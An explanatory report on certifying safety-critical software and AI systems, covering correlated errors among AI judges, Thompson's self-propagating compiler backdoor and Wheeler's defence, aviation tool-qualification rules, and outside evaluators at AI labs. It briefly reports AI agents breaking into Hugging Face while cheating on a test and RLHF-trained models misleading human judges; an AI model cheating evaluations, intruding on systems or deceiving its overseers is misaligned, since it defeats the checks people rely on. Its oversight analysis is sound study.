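The critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that

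- the students had followed no strict development method,
- 200 acceptance tests were too few,
- the programs were short and left little room for diversity,
- UCLA's own experiment had found very few identical faults, and
- a group of programs fails only if a majority give the same wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any joint failure.

Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 acceptance tests served only to show that a program was fit for the experiment, and the students had already tested their own programs before then. UCLA's longer specification prescribed algorithms, which reduces diversity. The UCLA researchers also counted identical faults without measuring how often programs failed on the same input, so they never tested independence. By Knight and Leveson's account, a NASA-led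 group that included one of the critics later tested independence on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected it.

These answers are convincing on the main point, though all the experiments used students and fairly small programs. The objection about identical answers is partly valid for programs with many possible outputs, because a computer can detect when three programs give three different answers. It isn't valid for the licensing official's checkers, because they output only "pass" or "fail", so two that are both wrong about a system always agree.

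Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and that reliability estimates that assume it may be too optimistic. They did not say that N-version programming never works. Language models have since made extra versions cheap to produce, and people have started experimenting with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Those versions are independent only to the extent that language models make different mistakes.

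### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Companies increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of models' mistakes with a score called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA measures agreement beyond chance, but it defines chance agreement as the level expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. CAPA also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, where these are available. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and are always fully confident. Independent models would agree on 52% of the questions, because both would be right on 49% and both would choose the same wrong option on 3%. If the two models actually agree on 76%, their CAPA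 score is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the models most similar to the judges were also more accurate, but with accuracy held fixed the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

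Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend using a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

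| Source of the answers | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true, so part of the excess agreement comes from the questions. The official still has a problem, because a judge that would choose the same wrong answer will pass it whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. They also found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

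Panels of judges have the same weakness. If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r at 0.3, that can never exceed 3.3, however many judges join. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put the value of a nine-model panel at about 2.2 independent votes and found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes by one Qwen model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independence predicts.

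Even a correctly measured r can understate the risk that all the checkers are wrong at once, because it describes only pairs. Eckhardt and Lee had doubted that a single correlation could capture how programs fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.46 between the errors of 15 leading models. A standard statistical model with this correlation predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3% (16 of 480). Some of those 16 questions may have had wrong answer keys, which would make every correct model look wrong.

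The correlation also varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model in forecasting 568 events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90 with each other. The two papers used different models and measures of error, so they don't contradict each other, but the official can't apply their figures to her own judges.

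### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A second tool can be very useful even if it isn't fully trustworthy, as long as the official compares more than two verdicts. The best example comes from compilers, which translate human-readable source code into the machine code that computers run.

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it compiled the login program, it added a back door that let Thompson in. When it compiled a compiler, it added both tricks to the new one. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, because the corrupt machine code would put them back every time. Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong. He could also have attacked an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, he added (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015).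 The same attack could in principle corrupt a proof checker whose source code is perfect.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a test that uses a second compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the official would do the following:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result, X, should behave as the source code specifies, although its machine code will look different because another compiler produced it.
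2. Use X to compile the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect file contains only what its source code specifies, it should be identical to Y, because both were built from that source by compilers that behave the same way. If it contains a trick that isn't in the source, Y lacks the trick and the two files differ.

For the test to work, the second compiler must translate this source code correctly and contain no trick aimed at it. The official needs the complete source code and the original settings. Compiling the same code twice must give exactly the same result, so the output can't depend on time stamps or random choices. She also has to trust the computer that runs the steps and the program that compares the files. In the slides for his 2009 dissertation defence, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling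 (DDC)*, Wheeler lists a formal proof of the method and demonstrations on three compilers, including the widely used GCC.

The second compiler can be slow, or have bugs that don't affect this source code. If it accidentally mistranslates the code, the files will almost certainly differ, and the official will get a false alarm rather than a false acceptance. To get a corrupt compiler past the test, an attacker would have to corrupt the second compiler too, so that it reproduces the first one's machine code exactly. Two verifiers that both output "proved" give much weaker evidence, because a broken verifier can easily give the same answer by luck. But even identical files show only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so any bug in the source code will be in both files.

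### The five kinds of independence applied

The first section listed five ways in which a check can be independent. The table applies them to five checks that the official might add:

| Second check | People and money | Code | Data | Specification | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another neural network verifier | Yes, if another team built it and the maker doesn't run it | Often partial, as with auto_LiRPA | Partial, since teams develop their tools on the same benchmarks | No, it reads the same file | Little difference if both compute bounds and split cases |
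| A second kernel, such as nanoda beside Lean's | Yes, if it has another author | Yes, unless someone ported parts of it | Yes, unless the proof's writer tried it on both kernels | No, it checks the same theorem | No, it applies the same logic |
| A certificate checker | Often no, since the verifier's team may write it | Mostly, but it may take its equations from the verifier | Not relevant, since the proof covers every allowed input | No | Partly, since it checks a proof without searching for one |
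| An AI judge | Only if neither its maker nor its operator gains from a pass | Hard for outsiders to establish | Doubtful, since models learn from much of the same text | No, if it gets the same marking instructions | Little difference if it judges another language model |
| A human review | Depends on who pays the reviewer | Yes, unless she relies on the maker's tools | Yes, if she chooses new cases | Yes, if she starts from the requirement | Yes, if she forms her own view first |

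Only the human reviewer is likely to return to the original requirement and notice that the specification omits something, such as fog. But a person can't check a proof with millions of steps, and a reviewer who sees the tool's result before she starts may just agree with it. The official should choose the second check according to what she doubts. A certificate checker works well if she doubts the verifier's search, but it does little to resolve doubts about whether ε is the right size.

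The official can't get r from the table, but she can measure what she needs with planted faults. She runs the first checker on all of them, then runs the second only on those the first missed. Suppose the first misses 10 out of 200, and the second misses 4 of those 10. The second then lets through 40% of the faults that reach it, however well it would do on the other 190. With only ten faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. To narrow it, she needs more faults that the first checker misses, which become harder to collect as that checker improves.

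## How certification rules qualify the tools

Under a procedure called tool qualification, the standards for aircraft, car and industrial software require more evidence for a tool when its errors could do more harm or when nobody else would notice them. They don't require anyone to measure how often a verifier misses a fault. In *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (2015), Darren Cofer of the avionics company Rockwell Collins explained that the purpose of qualification is to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the activity it eliminates, reduces or automates. If a tool replaces engineers who read code by hand and miss some faults, it only has to do as well as they did.

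A tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output and it takes over an activity that the standard requires. A neural network verifier therefore usually needs qualification for its proofs but not for its counterexamples, which engineers can easily check. Qualification applies only within a particular project, so a verifier that one aircraft maker has qualified isn't automatically qualified for another maker's project.

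### Aviation's three criteria and five levels

Aviation's rules for tools are in DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-215. It accompanies DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises both in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance*, though a maker can use another method if EASA approves it. Other industries can adopt DO-330 too, but AdaCore, which sells programming tools, points out that each has to define its own criteria for choosing a tool's qualification level.

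The criteria for airborne software are:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Compilers are an example.
2. The tool automates a verification activity and could fail to detect an error, and the maker also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
3. The tool automates a verification activity and could fail to detect an error, but the maker claims no further saving.

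The tool qualification level (TQL) then depends on how much harm the airborne software could do:

| Software level | Effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Serious injuries | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Much smaller safety margins | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Annoyance to the crew | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

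TQL-1 is the strictest tool qualification level. According to Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, TQL-5 has only 14 objectives, and TQL-4 adds another 24. At TQL-5, users must show that the tool meets their needs, but they don't need evidence about how its developer built it. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the developer must also write detailed requirements for the tool and verify the tool against them. Cofer describes the work at these levels as essentially what the standard requires for the safety-critical software itself.

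Makers therefore have reason to qualify a checking program instead of the program that produces the output. A maker who generates flight code automatically could try to qualify the generator at TQL-1, or qualify a separate checker for that code at TQL-5. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) similarly studied, for NASA, qualifying a certificate checker in place of the program that finds the proof. Their example was Kind 2, a model checker, which examines the states a system can reach. They also simulated qualifying Kind 2 itself because, as NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains, such tools had rarely gone through the process.

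### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses two judgements to set a tool's confidence level. Tool impact is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunctioning tool can't introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1, TD2 or TD3, depending on whether engineers have high, medium or lower confidence that they would prevent or detect the malfunction. A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. With TI2, TD2 leads to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3, the most demanding level. The danger posed by the car's function affects which qualification methods the standard recommends, such as testing the tool or evaluating how its developer built it, but doesn't change the tool's level.

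IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, classifies tools by how they can affect the executable code. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool checks the design or the code, so its errors can leave a defect undiscovered but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable code. For T2 and T3, engineers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail, then reduce the risks they find. For T3, they also need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

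Lawford tried classifying two research tools under all three standards, assuming the most critical kind of software. QuantUM uses model checkers to work out how component failures could lead to a hazard. The Tabular Expression Toolbox checks that a table of requirements covers every input without contradictions, and can also generate code from the table.

| Use of the tool | DO-330 | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
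|---|---|---|---|
| QuantUM, safety analysis | TQL-5 | T2 | TCL3 |
| Toolbox, checking tables | TQL-5 | T2 | TCL2 |
| Toolbox, generating code | TQL-1 | T3 | TCL1 |

The aviation and car standards rank these uses in opposite orders. Code generation gets the strictest level in aviation but needs no qualification in a car, presumably because developers will test the generated code anyway. If no one repeats a safety analysis, an error in QuantUM could go unnoticed. Lawford calls the work preliminary and marks one of the car ratings as doubtful, but the comparison shows that "qualified" means different things in different industries. A neural network verifier that replaces tests would be T2 in a factory. In a car it would be TI2 and probably TD3, which together give TCL3, unless a later step would expose a false proof.

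### What DO-333 requires of a formal method

DO-333 supplements DO-178C for formal methods, which are mathematical ways of specifying and verifying software. It requires every notation in a formal analysis to have a precise mathematical meaning. The maker must also justify that the method is sound, and describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis.

Cofer stresses that the soundness requirement applies to the method, not the tool. The usual evidence is a peer-reviewed paper. For the interval calculation in the first section, the paper would prove that each computed interval contains every value the neuron can take, but not that the programmers implemented the calculation correctly. DO-333 leaves that question to tool qualification. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* describes a commercial kit that follows this division, with references on the soundness of the techniques, and plans,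 requirements and test cases for the tools.

For neural networks, soundness on paper may be the easiest of these requirements to meet. The ONNX file format has no formal semantics, so a maker would have to define every operation in the network exactly. The maker would also have to justify the assumption of exact arithmetic, which the attacks by Szász and colleagues make harder.

### A neural network verifier under DO-330

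Suppose an aircraft has a small neural network that estimates airspeed from other instruments when ice blocks the usual sensor. A failure could cause serious injuries, so the software is level B. The maker has used a verifier to prove that the estimate changes by no more than 5 knots when each reading changes by no more than its instrument's known error. Because of this proof, the maker wants to drop 2,000 tests of the compiled program. The licensing official has to decide what evidence the maker must provide that the verifier is reliable.

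The verifier needs qualification because its result would replace required tests and nobody would check that result. Criterion 1 doesn't apply, since the proof doesn't become part of the software. The 2,000 tests ran the compiled program, so besides jumps in the estimate, they could have exposed rounding errors or a faulty translation of the network. A proof about the network file covers neither of those errors. Dropping the tests would therefore eliminate checks that the verifier doesn't perform, which puts it under criterion 2 and, for level B software, at TQL-4. If the tests had only looked for jumps, the maker could argue that the verifier automates the same activity and belongs under criterion 3, at TQL-5.

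In Lawford's own example of criterion 2, a maker proves that code meets its detailed requirements and then omits the unit tests, which supports the stricter reading. The official should therefore start from TQL-4, which has 38 objectives, instead of TQL-5, which has 14. The maker could strengthen his case for TQL-5 by keeping enough tests of the compiled program to cover what the proof leaves out. If the software were level C or D, the dispute wouldn't matter, because both criteria lead to TQL-5.

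At either level he owes her:

1. A statement in the project's certification plan of what the verifier is for, which tests it replaces and which level he claims.
2. Tool operational requirements, which describe the verifier from the user's side. One might be: "For a network of fully connected and ReLU layers, report 'proved' only if no allowed input breaks the property."
3. The verifier itself, an installation report and records that identify its exact version and settings.
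4. Test cases, procedures and results which show that the verifier meets those requirements, and that the requirements cover what the project needs from it.
5. Quality assurance records which show that the team followed its plans and used the verifier as intended.

TQL-4 adds the developer's requirements for the verifier's internal design, and reviews and tests against them. If a university tool grew over several years without such documents, someone would have to write them afterwards. DO-333 separately requires the justification of the method described above.

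The official still has to judge whether the test cases are good enough, because DO-330 sets no maximum rate of false proofs. She could set her own limit, for example 5%, by requiring that the verifier give no false proofs on 59 independent planted counterexamples in networks with the same kinds of layer as the airspeed network. Expected answers on ordinary examples would be much weaker evidence.

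The maker might instead avoid qualification by running two verifiers and accepting a proof only when they agree. Lawford finds that a literal reading of DO-330 and ISO 26262 would not then require either tool to be qualified. Cofer thinks qualification is probably needed even then, and the false proofs that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared support his caution. Lawford's toolbox has a similar weakness, since it sends each table to two separate provers that depend on the same stored copy. Lawford concludes that the toolbox must be qualified even though the provers need not be.

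### Why qualification is weaker than soundness

Qualification shows that a tool meets its stated requirements in a stated use. No finite set of tests can establish soundness, because soundness must hold for every input. Before its developers fixed the pooling bug, α,β-CROWN could have passed any number of tests in which the pooling step equalled the window's width. A maker could have qualified it on those tests and then received a false proof for a network whose step and width differed.

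Cofer, who works on both sides of this divide, says formal methods researchers imagine a far higher bar for verification tools than the standards actually set. He sees a mismatch between the evidence that qualification requires and the right way to establish confidence in these tools. But he doesn't want regulators to require proof that a tool is sound, because that would discourage companies from using formal methods at all. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools (Dagstuhl Seminar 15182)*, by Cofer, Klein and colleagues (2015), reports on a meeting where researchers discussed these barriers.

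The defence has merit, because a company that can't afford to qualify a verifier will go back to reviews and tests, which also miss faults. A verification tool can't insert an error into the aircraft, so harm requires both a fault in the software and a failure to detect it. Limiting approval to a stated use also reduces the risk. If the operational requirements for the airspeed verifier allow only fully connected and ReLU layers, a bug in how it handles average pooling can't affect the result.

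The defence is weaker when a proof replaces the tests that might have caught the verifier's mistake, which is why criterion 2 exists. It also relies on most of the software being correct before the tool checks it. A tool might pass every sound component and 5% of faulty ones. If careful development leaves 1% of components faulty, about one in 2,000 of those that pass will be faulty. If 27% are faulty, roughly the share of photographs on which the official's classifier failed its robustness formula, the figure rises to about one in 55. A standard for qualifying tools that works for conventional flight code may therefore be too lenient for neural networks.

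### How far the rules reach machine learning

Qualifying the verifier still leaves open what the maker has to prove about the network. DO-178C assumes that engineers break requirements down into smaller ones until each piece of code has a stated purpose, but a trained network's weights have no stated purpose. SAE's 2021 gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why engineers couldn't reliably use the existing standards for AI.

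EASA and Collins Aerospace explored one way to fill the gap in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. They applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, which ground crews use to plan maintenance. The properties they checked included stability, robustness and monotonicity (Cofer, 2023). For a bearing, monotonicity could mean that the predicted life never rises as the signs of wear increase. EASA concludes in its summary of the report that formal methods can provide evidence for some of its certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. The example was favourable because people have time to notice a mistake in an estimate used on the ground.

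EASA's newer rules were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and which EASA presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that by September the agency had not published its responses or a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. A separate concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

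In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also addressed tools that contain AI, such as a language model that reviews test results. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This applies DO-330's principle to a new kind of tool, but the paper doesn't explain how to test a language model against operational requirements when small changes in wording can change its answers.

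The most awaited aviation standard, ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with use cases and supporting information to follow in mid-2027. The maker of the airspeed network can follow the draft, but the official can't yet treat it as an agreed standard.

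Meanwhile, some research addresses the most critical functions. In July 2026 the American regulator published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a technical report on a level A system. The report uses Overarching Properties, an approach in which the maker argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. With this approach, a network does not have to fit DO-178C's detailed objectives, but the official has to judge an argument instead of going through a list.

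Outside aviation, ISO/PAS 8800 has covered AI safety in road vehicles since 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, so it is the closest of these documents to the airspeed proof. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, cites a draft called ISO 22440, which has an appendix on how to classify and qualify tools that contain AI.

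## What human certifiers can check with outside tools

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages and relied on about 40,000 lines of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years, the editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy". They were 99% certain that the proof was right but couldn't certify it, because they had no way to check all the computer calculations.

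In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a version of the proof that a computer could check completely. It took until 2014. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), by Hales and colleagues, describes a proof in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The theorem itself is short. For every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

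N(V, r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Here V is the set of centres of non-overlapping balls of radius 1, and N(V, r) is the number of centres within distance r of a fixed point. A sphere of radius r has the volume of r³ such balls, so the first term means that the balls fill at most π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. The second term allows for balls at the edge, which matter less as r grows.

Checking one part of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a long list of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time. A mathematician can read the theorem in minutes, but someone has to do it, because HOL Light checks the proof, not whether the theorem is the one intended. For example, the theorem requires the centres of balls of radius 1 to be at least 2 apart, so that the balls don't overlap. If the team had typed 3 instead of 2, the theorem would still have been true, with a proof of a few lines,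 and HOL Light would have accepted it.

People also had to check the connections between proof assistants. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes work in three proof assistants, with the ultimate aim of bringing everything into one. The finished proof still uses two, so someone has to confirm that the result proved in Isabelle is the same one assumed in the HOL Light proof. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck* (2014), Mark Adams explained how to move the HOL Light proof into another system, HOL Zero, and audit it there.

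A licensing official can likewise judge whether the statement and its assumptions are right and use tools to check the long deduction.

### Certifying a network step by step

Suppose she has to certify the airspeed network from the previous section, whose maker has proved that known instrument errors change the estimate by no more than 5 knots. She could proceed like this:

1. She reads the specification, for which she needs the original requirement, the formal file and the instruments' data sheets. If the file rescales speeds of 0 to 400 knots to numbers from 0 to 1, the limit of 5 knots should appear as 0.0125. A writer who typed 0.05 would have proved a limit of 20 knots. She should also notice that a network stuck at 250 knots meets the specification perfectly, so she needs a separate requirement for accuracy. She has to take the maker's word for the instrument errors unless the instruments'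 manufacturer confirms them.

2. She lists the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to count and that the proof doesn't itself check. It includes the translation of the network file into equations, the proof checker, the compiler and the flight computer's arithmetic. For this she needs the build records, with the version of every component. A proof assistant can print the axioms behind a theorem, but no tool can list what the maker forgot to record, so she has to trust that the records are complete.

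3. She reruns the proof on her own computer with another checker. She needs the network file, the specification and the proof certificate. If there is no certificate, she can only run a second verifier, preferably one that shares no code with the first. She no longer has to trust the maker about the deduction, but she still has to trust that the file matches the network in the aircraft. If she can get a flight unit, she can compare the two. Agreement on 2,995 random inputs would show with 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than one input in a thousand, though she would probably miss a trigger that responds to one rare input.

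4. She adds secret test cases. She needs the compiled program on the real hardware, and flight recordings that the maker has never seen, perhaps from an airline. Before the test she can deposit a digital fingerprint of the cases with a third party, so that she can later prove she didn't change them. Unless she picks the unit from the production line herself, she has to trust that it is the same as the ones on sale.

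5. She inspects the failures. She needs the inputs and outputs of her own tests and the full logs of the maker's, and she has to trust that nobody removed entries from those logs. The maker will want to see the cases that failed, but he might then repair only those. If she has 4,000 cases, she can run 1,000, hand over the failures, and keep the other 3,000 for the repaired version. If it passes them all, she can claim a failure rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence.

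6. She signs a certificate that names the exact version, the specification, the checkers and tests, and everything she took on trust.

The procedure is weaker for a chatbot, which usually has no proof to rerun. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company receives every question the official sends, so her test cases stay secret only until she first uses them. The developer also supplies most of the evidence. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic that relied on capability tests, an alignment audit, trials with model organisms and observations of models in use. METR had some measurements of its own, but it hadn't collected them for the review. A developer who wanted to mislead a reviewer could have left out unfavourable results.

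A reviewer can reject a bad argument even when the developer supplied the evidence. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that this section of a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions.

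### How people go wrong with tools

The first step assumes that the official can tell a good specification from a bad one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants judged whether sets of formal rules for a player in a simple capture-the-flag game would keep the player out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They did better on valid rules than on invalid ones because they tended to approve whatever they saw. In a certifier, that tendency is more dangerous than rejecting too much. People who knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

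Tools can worsen this tendency to approve. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort breast X-rays into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten X-rays and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

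| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread most of the X-rays that came with wrong suggestions. An official who reads "proved" before she reads the specification is in a similar position, so she should write down her own view before she sees the result.

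A certifier's task is harder if developers have trained the system to win human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after such training. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems. The judges had only 3 to 10 minutes per answer, so a certifier with more time might do better.

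Help from AI doesn't reliably solve the problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. So although the official will be most tempted to use AI on work she can't do well herself, she should expect it to help most on work she could do well without it.

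An investigation in 2026 shows how hard it is for people to check AI systems without relying on AI. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two employees of the nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt, from another nonprofit, investigated. They spent six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

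The agents also weren't independent of the system under investigation. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. If models from one family tend to overlook the same things, the agents may have missed whatever the attackers would have missed. An investigator can measure how much the agents miss by adding a few dozen transcripts with known misconduct to the ones they review and counting how many of those they report.

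### What embedded evaluators may see

Every step of the official's procedure needs access that only the developer can give. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise.

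The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

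Anthropic's arrangement with METR answers much of that objection. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees now have desks and laptops at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or exchanges with lawyers, and they normally can't see the models' architecture. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can demand cuts, only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can complain publicly if it finds the cuts excessive. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

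OpenAI's terms are tighter. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
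- Goodfire analyses the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees they may interview. It can ask Apollo to cut confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be cut just because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or evidence of its own before it can publish anything it learned from an employee. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo has to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

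The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because an evaluator who can question only approved people about approved models can check the developer's claims but is less likely to find problems the developer hasn't thought of or doesn't want found.

Interviews also reveal less if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

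### Who checks the certifiers

In older industries, a certifier has to satisfy an accreditation body. Three international standards set out what such a body looks for:

| Standard | Whom it covers | Some of its demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Validate any non-standard method, and compare results with other laboratories where possible |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Don't design or sell what you certify, and have someone who took no part in the evaluation make the decision |
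| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Have auditors who are competent in AI |

Comparing laboratories' results is the most useful of these demands for measuring errors. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with a reference value or with each other. The equivalent for AI audits would be to send several auditors the same models, some with planted faults.

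A certificate from a body accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 shows that a company has suitable procedures for managing AI, as another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires, not that any particular model passed a test. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, so the chain of checks ultimately depends on people trusting each other.

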